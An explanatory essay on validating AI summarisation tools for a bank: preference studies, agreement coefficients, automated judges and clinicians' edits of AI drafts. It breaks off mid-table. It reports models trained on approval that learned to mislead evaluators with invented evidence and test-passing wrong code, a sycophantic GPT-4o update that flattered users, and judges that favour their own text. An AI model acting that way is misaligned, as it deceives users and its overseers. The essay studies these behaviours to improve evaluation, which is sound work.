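A judge's preference is less informative if the judge wants something different from the reader. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a paper on vaccines. A researcher may want its methods and statistics, while a family doctor may want to know what to tell patients, so a summary that suits one could be useless to the other.

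Twenty volunteers, including scientists, nurses and students, supplied questions that came up in their own work. For each question, the software found ten abstracts of research papers. Two language models then each wrote two summaries, one with a description of the volunteer's background in the prompt and one without. The volunteer picked a favourite by comparing the summaries in pairs, and could reject both in a pair. The volunteers completed 140 questions this way.

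Information about the reader helped the stronger model write summaries that readers preferred. The researchers estimate that in a final round, readers would choose its personalised summary over its general one about 65% of the time (interval roughly 50% to 77%). The weaker model was worse at using the same information.

The researchers then tested whether automatic scores could predict these choices. Agreement between the scores and the choices ranged from −0.18 to 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores from language models that were given the reader's role and needs did no better than the rest.

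Cachola and colleagues did not ask other people to judge the same summaries. They deliberately left out this usual check on agreement because readers with different needs ought to disagree. The study therefore doesn't show how well one person can choose for another. Still, if software given a reader's background could not predict her choice, a validator shouldn't assume that a colleague could.

At the bank, several teams might read the summary of the late-fee call. The handler needs to know about the landlord's $60 charge because it affects the offer. The team that maintains the app needs the date and a description of the fault. If 50 handlers choose version A in 70% of comparisons and 50 app staff choose version B in 70% of theirs, the combined result is an even split, even though each team clearly prefers one version. The bank should report each team's result separately and, when compensation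 is at stake, rely on the handlers' result.

People who do the same job may also prefer different models. In simulations based on the Arena votes, Fradkin and colleagues found that for 53% of individual users, the best of ten models was not the one that was best for the average user. Some of that variation may come from changes in users' tastes from one vote to the next.

### When developers train a model on approval

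A preference study is also weaker evidence if the tool's developers have already trained it on people's preferences. Many developers do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare or rate a model's responses. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements, and adjust the first model until its responses get high predicted scores.

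A validator could check a loan model's scores against actual defaults even if developers had adjusted the model until loan officers approved of its scores. A summariser has no comparable outcome to check against, so validators may be tempted to ask the same people whose approval shaped the tool.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reviewer's approval of a draft is A = Q + S, where Q is how useful the draft is and S is any appeal that adds nothing to its usefulness, such as a confident tone. If Q and S vary independently and follow normal distributions, then choosing drafts for high approval raises both. The share of the gain in approval that comes from usefulness is

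σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_S²),

where σ_Q and σ_S are the standard deviations of Q and S. If both vary equally, half the gain is real. If appeal has twice the standard deviation of usefulness, only 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of it is.

Reward models can make this worse by exaggerating people's tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that these models favour vague statements and jargon more than people do.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect on tasks with known answers. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. In both cases, the reward stood in for human approval. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program.

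| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions; human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the outputs after training, although the models were hardly more correct. The models got better at defending wrong answers, with invented evidence or more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the models became more correct and misled people much less often.

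The models in this experiment were small and are now old, and the tasks did not include summaries. A current model might gain more real quality from the same training. But the evaluators, like a complaint handler, had a source they could check and too little time to check it properly.

OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger or impulsive plans.

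Part of the cause was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI called this signal "often useful" but said the changes had weakened its main reward signal.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off" before its release, but that OpenAI set aside their doubts and went ahead because of good results from A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares their reactions. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' reactions, so users' approval in these tests was not an independent check.

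A tool that drafts letters could go wrong in a similar way. The bank might ask its supplier for warmer letters because customers prefer them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training five models to be warmer increased their factual errors. The bank should therefore repeat its source checks after any change of tone.

The same thing can happen without any training. If the bank's developers try twenty sets of instructions for the summariser and keep the one that handlers like best, they have selected for approval just as RLHF does, though less intensively. Using new handlers for the final study corrects for chance in the first group's choices, but not for weaknesses that most handlers share, such as trusting a confident summary. The validator should ask the developers what feedback they used to build and adjust the tool,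 and base the main accuracy check on something they didn't use, such as new lists of key facts kept from the developers.

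## Measuring agreement between reviewers, human and automated

When one person checks 300 summaries, the ratings reflect that person's judgment. To find out how much the ratings depend on the choice of reviewer, a validator can have a second reviewer rate the same summaries independently and measure how often the two agree. The second reviewer can be a person or an automated judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a human. The same agreement statistics work in both cases, but different statistics can give opposite impressions of the same data.

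### Two reviewers and 100 summaries

Suppose two reviewers at the bank each accept or reject the same 100 summaries, with these invented results:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 94 | 3 | 97 |
| A rejects | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of summaries that get the same verdict from both reviewers, here (94 + 1)/100 = 95%. It is high mostly because both reviewers accept nearly everything. If A had rejected 3 summaries and B had rejected 4, each chosen at random, they would still have agreed on about 93.

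Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated. In that case, both reviewers would accept a summary with probability 0.97 × 0.96 and both would reject it with probability 0.03 × 0.04, so pₑ ≈ 0.932 and κ ≈ 0.26.

Not everyone accepts this definition of chance. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter from a statistics handbook, objects that Cohen's pₑ is a probability of agreement only if the verdicts really are independent. Two competent reviewers who read the same summary don't give independent verdicts. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different pₑ:

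pₑ = 2q(1 − q),

where q is the average share of summaries that the reviewers accept. Gwet reasons that reviewers guess only when they are unsure, so chance agreement should never exceed 50%. With q = 0.965, pₑ is only 0.068 and AC1 ≈ 0.95.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

The observed disagreement Dₒ is 0.05. The expected disagreement Dₑ is what would result from pairing all 200 verdicts (193 acceptances and 7 rejections) at random. This is 2 × 193 × 7 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.068, so α ≈ 0.26, almost the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage of working for any number of reviewers and any rating scale. It can also be calculated when some ratings are missing, as *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* explains, provided that each item has at least two. That would suit a bank where six reviewers share the work and nobody sees every summary.

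The bank mainly wants to know whether reviewers agree on which summaries are bad. A and B issued 7 rejections between them, and 2 of those were for the same summary, so their agreement on rejections is 2/7 ≈ 0.29. The same calculation for acceptances gives 188/193 ≈ 0.97.

| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 95% | How often do the two give the same verdict? |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | How far do they agree beyond what their rejection rates alone would produce? |
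| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.26 | Much the same, but for any number of reviewers and with gaps in the data |
| AC1 | 0.95 | How often do they agree, after a small allowance for guesses? |
| Agreement on rejections | 0.29 | When one rejects a summary, how often does the other reject it too? |

Real reviewers show the same pattern. In *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, clinicians' agreement averaged 0.97 when a finding was absent and 0.25 when it was present.

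### Choosing between the coefficients

Researchers call the low kappa in a table like this one the kappa paradox. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) gives real examples from interviews with psychiatric patients. Two clinicians agreed on whether 17 of 19 patients had antisocial personality disorder, which gave a kappa of 0.44 and an AC1 of 0.87. Another pair agreed on whether 9 of 10 patients had paranoid personality disorder, but their kappa was 0 because one of them never made the diagnosis. The paper, which Gwet co-wrote, recommends using AC1, or at least reporting it alongside kappa.

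AC1 has a weakness that matters more for the bank, which is that a validator who relies on it can miss a reviewer who has done no work. If B had accepted all 100 summaries without reading them, while A still rejected 3, raw agreement would be 97% and AC1 about 0.97, but kappa would be 0.

Kappa also changes with the mix of summaries. If the two reviewers had both accepted 48 summaries and both rejected 47, with the same five disagreements, raw agreement would still be 95%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.90. When rejections are rare, a single summary can change kappa substantially. Kappa would have fallen from 0.26 to −0.02 if the reviewers had both accepted the one summary they both rejected, and risen to 0.42 if they had both rejected one more.

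Standard labels for these numbers don't help much. On one popular scale, a kappa of 0.26 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect", so agreement on the same 100 summaries would fall near either end depending on the coefficient. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the scale is inappropriate for AC1 because AC1 isn't comparable to kappa.

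The simplest solution is to publish the four counts so that readers can work out any of these figures. If the validator has to pick one number, agreement on rejections is the most useful for the bank, but 7 rejections are far too few to estimate it well. The validator could have both reviewers read extra summaries of difficult calls, where rejections are more common, and report those results separately.

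### High agreement in a Dutch hospital

The Dutch hospital study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, shows how averages and high agreement can hide the worst cases. Two clinicians from a pool of eight independently scored each pair of summaries, and the median total was 14 out of 15 for both kinds. The reviewers also appeared consistent. Their agreement on the totals, measured with Gwet's AC2, a coefficient for ordered ratings, was 0.87 for the AI summaries and 0.85 for the physicians'.

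The clinicians also answered yes or no to whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use:

| Answers from the two reviewers | AI summaries | Physician summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 249 (85.3%) | 279 (95.5%) |
| One yes, one no | 34 (11.6%) | 13 (4.5%) |
| Both no | 9 (3.1%) | 0 |

At least one reviewer distrusted 43 of the AI summaries and 13 of the physicians'. The reviewers agreed much less about trust than about total scores. The counts for the AI summaries give an alpha of only about 0.28. Of the 52 "no" answers about trusting these summaries, 18 were for summaries that both reviewers distrusted, so agreement on distrust was 0.35.

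The median score would still be 14 if all nine rejected summaries had received the lowest possible score, so readers could not have detected the rejections from it. The researchers acknowledge that the AC2 of 0.87 is high partly because reviewers scored most summaries near the top of the scale. AC2 also gives partial credit for close scores, so two reviewers who nearly always award 13, 14 or 15 will have a high AC2 even if they have little idea which summaries are worse.

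Twenty AI summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these left out the course of the patient's illness and nine left out the plan for managing it.

The researchers gave no criteria for the trust question, and they point out that clinicians may recognise AI writing and trust it less for that reason. The summaries also came from GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The bank would still want to know about a similar result, because if both reviewers rejected 3.1% of its summaries, that would be 62 customers a month. Someone should read every rejected summary in the sample before anyone reports an average.

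### When reviewers share a blind spot

Agreement between reviewers shows that another reviewer would probably give the same rating, but it doesn't show that the rating is right. Reviewers without the recording would probably all accept the late-fee summary that omits the landlord's $60, no matter how many there were.

Disagreement between reviewers is better evidence of error than agreement is of accuracy. If a summary is either acceptable or not, two reviewers who give different verdicts can't both be right. A and B disagreed on 5 of 100 summaries, so their average error rate is at least 2.5%. But their 95% agreement puts no useful upper limit on that rate, because they could both be wrong about many of the 94 summaries they both accepted.

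The Dutch clinicians had this kind of blind spot because they reviewed the summaries without the full patient records. They identified no hallucinations in the 292 AI summaries, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because a plausible invention would have looked the same to them as a fact from the record. Williams and colleagues' reviewers, who had the patients' notes, found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries. The task and model were different, so the Dutch summaries may have been much better.

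The researchers reply that many doctors, such as those in primary care, read discharge summaries without the full record. That is a good reason to believe the results about how much readers trust the summaries, but readers' trust doesn't show whether the summaries are correct.

Training can also create blind spots. Suppose reviewers keep disagreeing about charges from third parties, such as the landlord, and their manager tells them to ignore these charges even though the bank's policy covers them. The reviewers will then agree more often, but they will also unanimously accept more bad summaries.

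To fix this, the bank needs at least one reviewer with different information or habits, rather than more reviewers of the same kind. This could be a handler who writes a key-fact list from the recording before seeing the summary, or someone from outside the team who knows the compensation policy.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

Reviewers sometimes disagree because they need different things from a summary, and both can be right. Suppose the customer with the late fee also said that, after her rent payment bounced, she was afraid of losing her flat. A handler who decides on compensation could reasonably accept a summary that leaves this out, because it doesn't change what the bank owes her. A colleague who looks for customers in financial difficulty would reasonably reject it. If the validator makes them settle on one verdict, the bank will lose either a summary the handler could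 use or a warning that the tool omits information the hardship team needs.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites research that found systematic disagreement even on the seemingly narrow question of whether one sentence follows from another. A majority vote on each item would hide that disagreement.

Averaging can do so as well. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, human graders disagreed substantially about individual statements, but an automated judge's scores tracked their average well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 over 59 evaluations. The paper treats this as support for automated grading, which is reasonable if the disagreements are mostly mistakes about the law, since averaging cancels some of them out. But averaging also hides differences in what people need, like those between the handlers and the app team.

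A validator can often tell the two kinds of disagreement apart by checking whether people who do the same job agree more often than people who do different jobs. Suppose two handlers agree on 95% of summaries and two hardship specialists agree on 94%, but a handler and a hardship specialist agree on only 78%. The two teams probably need different things. If every pair agreed on about 78%, unclear instructions or careless reading would be the more likely cause. The validator could also give each reviewer some of the same summaries again a few weeks later, because someone who contradicts her own earlier verdict isn't expressing a stable need.

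If two reviewers disagree about a fact, such as whether the customer mentioned $60, the validator should settle it by having someone play the recording. The validator should also record disagreements about what matters, noting each reviewer's job beside their verdict.

### Automated judges as extra reviewers

An automated judge can read all 2,000 of the bank's monthly summaries for much less than human reviewers would cost. The fairest way to assess the judge is to treat it as another reviewer and check whether it agrees with human reviewers as much as they agree with each other.

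OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models do professional work, measured how often experts agreed with each other and with an automated grader. Experts compared deliverables, such as reports and spreadsheets, on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which ones came from AI. Each comparison took them over an hour. A grader based on GPT-5 then made the same comparisons. Two verdicts counted as full agreement if they were the same, half agreement if only one was a tie, and no agreement if they were opposite. Average agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and the grader.

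Picking winners by coin toss would score 50% on this measure, so the experts beat chance by about 21 points and the grader by about 16. But the measure doesn't correct for chance, and lopsided results affect it just as they affected raw agreement in the table of 100 summaries. If a weak model loses 90% of its comparisons, a grader that always picks the human's work will agree with experts at least 90% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues did find higher agreement for weaker models.

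Three studies provide newer figures. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, reused the GDPval tasks and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge whether an AI's work was at least as good as an expert's. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares people's scores for answers on business cases with an automated judge's scores. *MKA* (2026) uses GDPval's measure of agreement for a narrower task, in which three experts and an automated judge marked professional work pass or fail on one criterion at a time.

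| Study | What counts as agreement | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Same choice between two deliverables | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Zeinali and colleagues | Same verdict on whether the AI did at least as well | 71.9% | Not measured |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within 10 percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *MKA* | Same pass or fail on one criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |

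Agreement seems to depend far more on the kind of question than on the date. People and judges agree almost completely about whether a piece of work meets a specific criterion, and much less about which of two pieces is better overall. For the bank, this favours asking a judge whether the summary mentions the landlord's charge over asking whether the summary is good. The first two rows do not establish that judges improved between 2025 and 2026, because the 71.9% is 23 of 32 comparisons, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 84%.

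A judge can also rank outputs well but mark them much too harshly. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven language models marked up to 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks (0.74), but its marks were 41 points out of 100 lower on average. The smaller Haiku 4.5 was only 6 points too low on average but had the lowest correlation (0.46). The models used a slightly different marking scheme and did not see the results of running the students' code, which may explain some of the harshness. On the business cases, by contrast, the judge was 6.4 points more lenient than people. Because the error can go in either direction, a bank has to check its own judge.

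This is the difference between ranking and calibration in a loan model. A harsh judge that ranks well can help the bank choose between two versions of its tool, but the bank needs to correct the judge's pass rate before reporting it.

### Self-preference, order and panels of judges

Language models tend to favour their own writing, which researchers call self-preference. GDPval's grader was an OpenAI model, and it agreed less with experts when it assessed work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues note that this fits earlier findings of self-preference. Agreement could also be lower because people find it harder to tell strong models' work apart from an expert's.

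Using the same model to write and judge the bank's summaries creates a further risk, because a model that left out the landlord's charge as minor may also approve a summary that omits it. A judge from another developer is safer. To test for bias, the validator can have people and the judge rate summaries from two developers' models, then check whether the judge favours one model's summaries more than people do.

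A judge may also favour whichever text comes first, or whichever comes second. Suppose it picks the first text in 30 of 100 pairs regardless of content, and in the other 70 it agrees with human readers, who prefer the new version 60% of the time. If the new version always comes first, it wins 30 + 42 = 72 comparisons. If each version comes first equally often, as in the study by Zeinali and colleagues, the new version wins 15 + 42 = 57. Balancing the order removes the advantage of position, but the result is still closer to 50% than the human readers' 60%.

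An automated judge makes it practical for the bank to run every pair in both orders. The 30 careless verdicts would then flip, and the validator could set them aside or give those pairs to a person. The new version would win 42 of the remaining 70, which is the correct 60%.

Using several judges helps less than it seems. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to checking a statement against a call. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to make mistakes on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. The correction for repeated choices by the same handler applies here too, and gives

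9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes from nine judges. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than the 71.8% of its best member. All nine agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

Some of the apparent mistakes may be items on which people reasonably disagree, and newer models might do better. Still, the result suggests that a jury like the ten language models in MedFactEval may provide far fewer than ten independent judgments, so a unanimous verdict is not a good reason to skip human review.

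### Correcting a judge's pass rate

A validator who knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake can correct its overall pass rate. Suppose the bank's judge passes 93% of all summaries. People have also labelled a sample of summaries as good or bad, and the judge passes 98% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. If θ is the true share of good summaries, then

0.93 = 0.98θ + 0.50(1 − θ), so θ = (0.93 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50) ≈ 0.90.

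About 10% of the summaries are bad, but the judge flagged only 7%. In a month with 2,000 summaries, roughly 208 are bad and the judge passes 104 of them. The correction estimates how many summaries are bad but can't identify which of the 1,860 passed summaries are the bad ones.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the bank's 98% and 50% came from 200 good summaries and 50 bad ones, the interval for θ would run from about 85% to 95%. Running the judge on many more summaries would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 250 that people labelled. More of that uncertainty comes from the 98% than from the 50%, because nine in ten summaries are good.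 Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, then deciding how many more examples of each kind to label.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two pass rates, here 0.98 − 0.50 = 0.48. Dividing by 0.48 roughly doubles any error in the 93%, and a smaller gap would magnify it further. At a gap of zero, the judge passes good and bad summaries equally often, so its pass rate gives no information about quality.

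*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied AI agents that carry out transactions for customers and found that the automated judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of error that occurred. If the bank's judge caught one bad summary in five and flagged none in a random sample of 300, the upper limit on the share of bad summaries would be about 5%, compared with 1% for a reviewer who never misses one. If nobody had measured how many bad summaries the judge catches, the bank could not use that result to set an upper limit.

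The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a judge that decided whether pairs of points from different peer reviewers were similar. The researchers measured the error rates on 164 pairs, applied them to 65,704, and listed the assumption of constant rates as a limitation.

For the bank, that assumption is most likely to fail when it compares two versions of its tool. Suppose 90% of the summaries from each version are good, but the new version writes more smoothly, so the judge passes 80% of its bad summaries, compared with 50% of the old version's. The judge would then pass 93.2% of the old version's summaries and 96.2% of the new one's. If the validator corrected both figures with the error rates measured on the old version, it would get 90% and 96%, doubling the apparent difference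 between two equally good versions.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this on exam questions with known answers. In biology, one judge's gap was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's, and a comparison that used the same error rates for both favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. The bank would therefore have to label at least enough new summaries after each update to see whether the judge still makes the same mistakes. It could supplement the few bad summaries with seeded errors, which are mistakes added on purpose, though a judge may find those easier or harder to catch than real ones.

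Lee and colleagues treat the human labels as ground truth and assume that people have already resolved any disagreements. The 90% estimate is therefore only as reliable as the labels on the 250 summaries. If the labellers had no recordings, the 90% is an estimate of how many summaries people without recordings would accept, and the summary that leaves out the landlord's $60 would probably count as good.

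## What edits and acceptance show about drafts

A bank that wants ratings has to take staff away from other work. Evidence from everyday use takes less staff time to collect, because software can record which drafts people use, what they change and how long they take. Suppose the tool in the bank example also drafts the letter telling each customer the bank's decision. A handler reads each draft before sending it, so every month the bank collects 2,000 records of a person accepting or correcting the tool's work.

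Edits depend on the handler as well as on the draft, because a handler changes a letter only if she notices something and thinks it worth changing. This makes records of edits different from the loan model's defaults, which happen whether or not anyone has looked at the borrower's score.

### How often staff use drafts

Hospitals have published the most data on how people edit and accept AI drafts, because many of them use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In three live trials, staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In the 17.5% trial, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

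Low use in the same trial may have had causes other than poor drafts. When the hospital improved the model's instructions, physicians gave fewer thumbs-down ratings but used the drafts no more often. Use rose to 35.8% in a later period, after 17 nurses had joined the 27 physicians, so the change in users may have mattered more than the improvement in drafts.

The software's design also affects how often staff use drafts. If the bank's system opens every reply with the draft already in place, nearly all letters will start from one, so the rate of use won't indicate whether the drafts are good. A validator should find out how staff reach the drafts before interpreting the rate, and should report the rate separately for each team.

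### Edit distance

The usual measure of editing is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Researchers often divide it by the text's length to compare long documents with short ones. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) divides by the length of the longer version. The software vendor in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* instead counts changed words and divides by the number of words in the final text.

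Suppose a draft letter to the customer with the late fee contains "We will pay you $35." One handler remembers the landlord's charge and corrects the amount. Another accepts the amount but changes "We will" to "We'll."

| Edited sentence | Characters changed | Share of characters (Small and colleagues' measure) | Share of words (vendor's measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will pay you $95. | 1 | 1/20 = 5% | 1/5 = 20% |
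| We'll pay you $35. | 3 | 3/20 = 15% | 2/4 = 50% |

The correction worth $60 to the customer scores lower than the change of tone on both measures. Percentages from the two measures also can't be compared with each other. A handler who cuts a 150-word draft to 50 words has changed about 67% of it by one formula and 200% by the other.

Small and colleagues also measured how much the meaning changed. Software converts each version of a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The change in meaning is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists, so it is 0 when they point in the same direction. The contraction would barely affect this measure, but the correction to $95 probably wouldn't affect it much either, since both versions are about paying the same customer.

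It takes longer to read the edits, but a validator learns more from them. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages in visit notes by 73 clinicians. Clinicians changed details of tests, procedures or orders in 40.0% of these passages, symptoms in 30.3% and medication in 27.3%. They changed style in only 7.2%. (One passage could count in several categories.)

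These were mostly changes of substance, but not all corrected mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a clinician added that a patient lives with a spouse, which the clinician might have known without anyone mentioning it during the visit. The researchers also sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so the results don't show how many errors clinicians left uncorrected. The bank could learn more from its own records by having handlers mark each substantial edit as a wrong fact, a missing fact, new information or a matter of taste.

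### Less editing and more invented content

Small and colleagues, at New York University, tested whether a model's drafts need less editing than physicians' drafts. For 100 hospital admissions from December 2023, they paired a physician's account of the patient's stay with one generated by a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents (doctors in training) edited both versions without knowing who or what had written them. For each patient, a resident had ten minutes to read the records and three minutes to edit each version to make it complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented content.

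On average, the residents edited 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. The paper concludes that the model's accounts were better before editing. However, they were also longer, at 282 words against 226, so the same amount of editing would be a smaller percentage of the text. The residents changed 617 characters of the model's text and 782 of the physicians', a difference that was not statistically significant.

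Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions, again without knowing which was which. Two of them judged each pair, for 200 comparisons in all. They found no significant difference in overall quality and rated the model's versions as more complete, but the model's versions contained more invented content. The physician's version had less of it in 52 comparisons and the model's in 19, with no difference in the other 129. In 43 of the 52, the difference was slight.

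Less editing did not necessarily mean a better draft, because the residents had only three minutes and did not keep editing until each text met the standard. They changed a smaller share of the model's text and left more invented content in it, so they probably should have made some edits that they didn't. A validator who had only the editing percentages would have counted those missing edits in the tool's favour.

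The models are old and could not read a whole record at once, so the tool had to summarise summaries. This workaround, which newer models don't need, caused some of the errors and often put events in the wrong order. The hospital has since worked with its software supplier to link statements in the drafts to the original notes, which makes the statements quicker to check.

### Estimating edits from old replies

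Dartmouth researchers estimated how much editing drafts would need without asking anyone to edit one. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same patient messages. An automated judge looked for each sentence of the clinician's reply in the draft. If it finds M matches, the clinician would have to add A unmatched sentences from the reply and delete D leftover sentences from the draft. The score is

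F1 = 2M / (2M + A + D).

F1 is 1 if the draft needs no changes and 0 if nothing matches. Suppose a draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two of them match. Then M = 2, A = 3 and D = 8, so F1 = 4/15 ≈ 0.27.

The best model in the study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 with roughly these proportions, which the paper interprets as a 26% reduction in editing. In the ten-sentence example, though, the clinician would read ten sentences, delete eight and write three, which might well take longer than writing all five herself. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns of this, but also says that the team has not yet measured how long physicians spend editing. The study is therefore evidence of how much drafts differ from clinicians' replies, but not of whether they save time.

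The researchers also tested one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician. The reply scored 0.24, slightly worse than the best model. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a draft is bad, because two competent people can answer the same message in different words and with different advice.

The comparison was more useful for finding specific gaps. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2% of their drafts. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug complained of constant nausea, the physician asked whether she could be pregnant, while the draft was about adjusting her diet.

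The bank could run the same comparison overnight on last year's letters. That would be an easy way to find out, for example, that the tool's letters never include a request for receipts. But a validator shouldn't use the score as a measure of quality without knowing how well one handler's letters match another's.

### Time saved and harm ratings at Stanford

In a ten-week pilot in 2025, eleven physicians in one Stanford hospital unit received a draft summary of each patient's stay every morning. *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract named after the tool, reports that physicians used the drafts, with edits, for 219 of 384 discharges (57%). They rated the potential harm of only 100 drafts, on the assumption that nobody had edited them. They saw no potential for harm in 88, potential for mild harm in 11 and for moderate harm in one. (Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*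 gives 21 ratings of mild harm, but that would make 110 ratings in all.)

The physicians chose which drafts to rate, and they mostly chose ones they had used. They rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they didn't use (7%). If the unused drafts were worse, the ratings make the tool look safer than it was. The abstract doesn't split the harm ratings by use, but the extremes are easy to calculate if the rated drafts were typical of their group:

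- If physicians had used all 12 drafts with some potential for harm, the share across all discharges would be (12/88 × 219) / 384 ≈ 8%.
- If they had used none of the 12, it would be 165/384 ≈ 43%.

The higher figure is unlikely because every unused draft would have to be potentially harmful. Still, the range shows how little we can infer from the 100 ratings about the other 284 discharges.

Physicians could also report only the errors they noticed. They found omissions in 25% of the rated drafts. Many of these involved test results stored outside the notes or events that occurred after the overnight draft, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). A physician treating the patient has a good chance of spotting such a gap, and a much better one than a bank handler who didn't take the call.

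The physicians greatly overestimated how much time the tool saved them. They thought it saved more than ten minutes per summary, and nearly a third put the saving above 15 minutes, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The hospital's logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. Of the seven physicians with earlier data, five became faster, by up to 2.9 minutes, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. The researchers think revising a draft felt like less work than writing one.

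That feeling may be valuable in itself. The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although their reported task load did not change significantly. But everyone in the pilot had the tool, and the researchers compared the results with the same unit's earlier ones. Burnout scores could also have improved because patients were less ill in August than in May, or because physicians felt better when someone was trying to help them. The researchers would have needed a similar group without the tool to rule out these explanations.

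Trials of message drafts also show that a tool can make work feel easier without saving time. In one trial that Hu and colleagues reviewed, staff reported less strain but took as long as before to reply. In another, physicians spent longer reading and wrote longer replies. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved about 20 seconds per message, though the effort of reviewing them may offset this. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened. To find out how much time its tool saves, the bank should check the timestamps as well as ask the handlers.

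### Why an unedited draft is ambiguous

A handler who sends a draft unchanged may have checked it and found nothing wrong, or she may not have checked it at all. The record is the same in both cases. Suppose the bank's handlers send 900 of 1,000 drafts unedited, and that they edit only to correct serious errors. At least two situations would produce these invented figures:

| | Good drafts, careful handlers | Worse drafts, hurried handlers |
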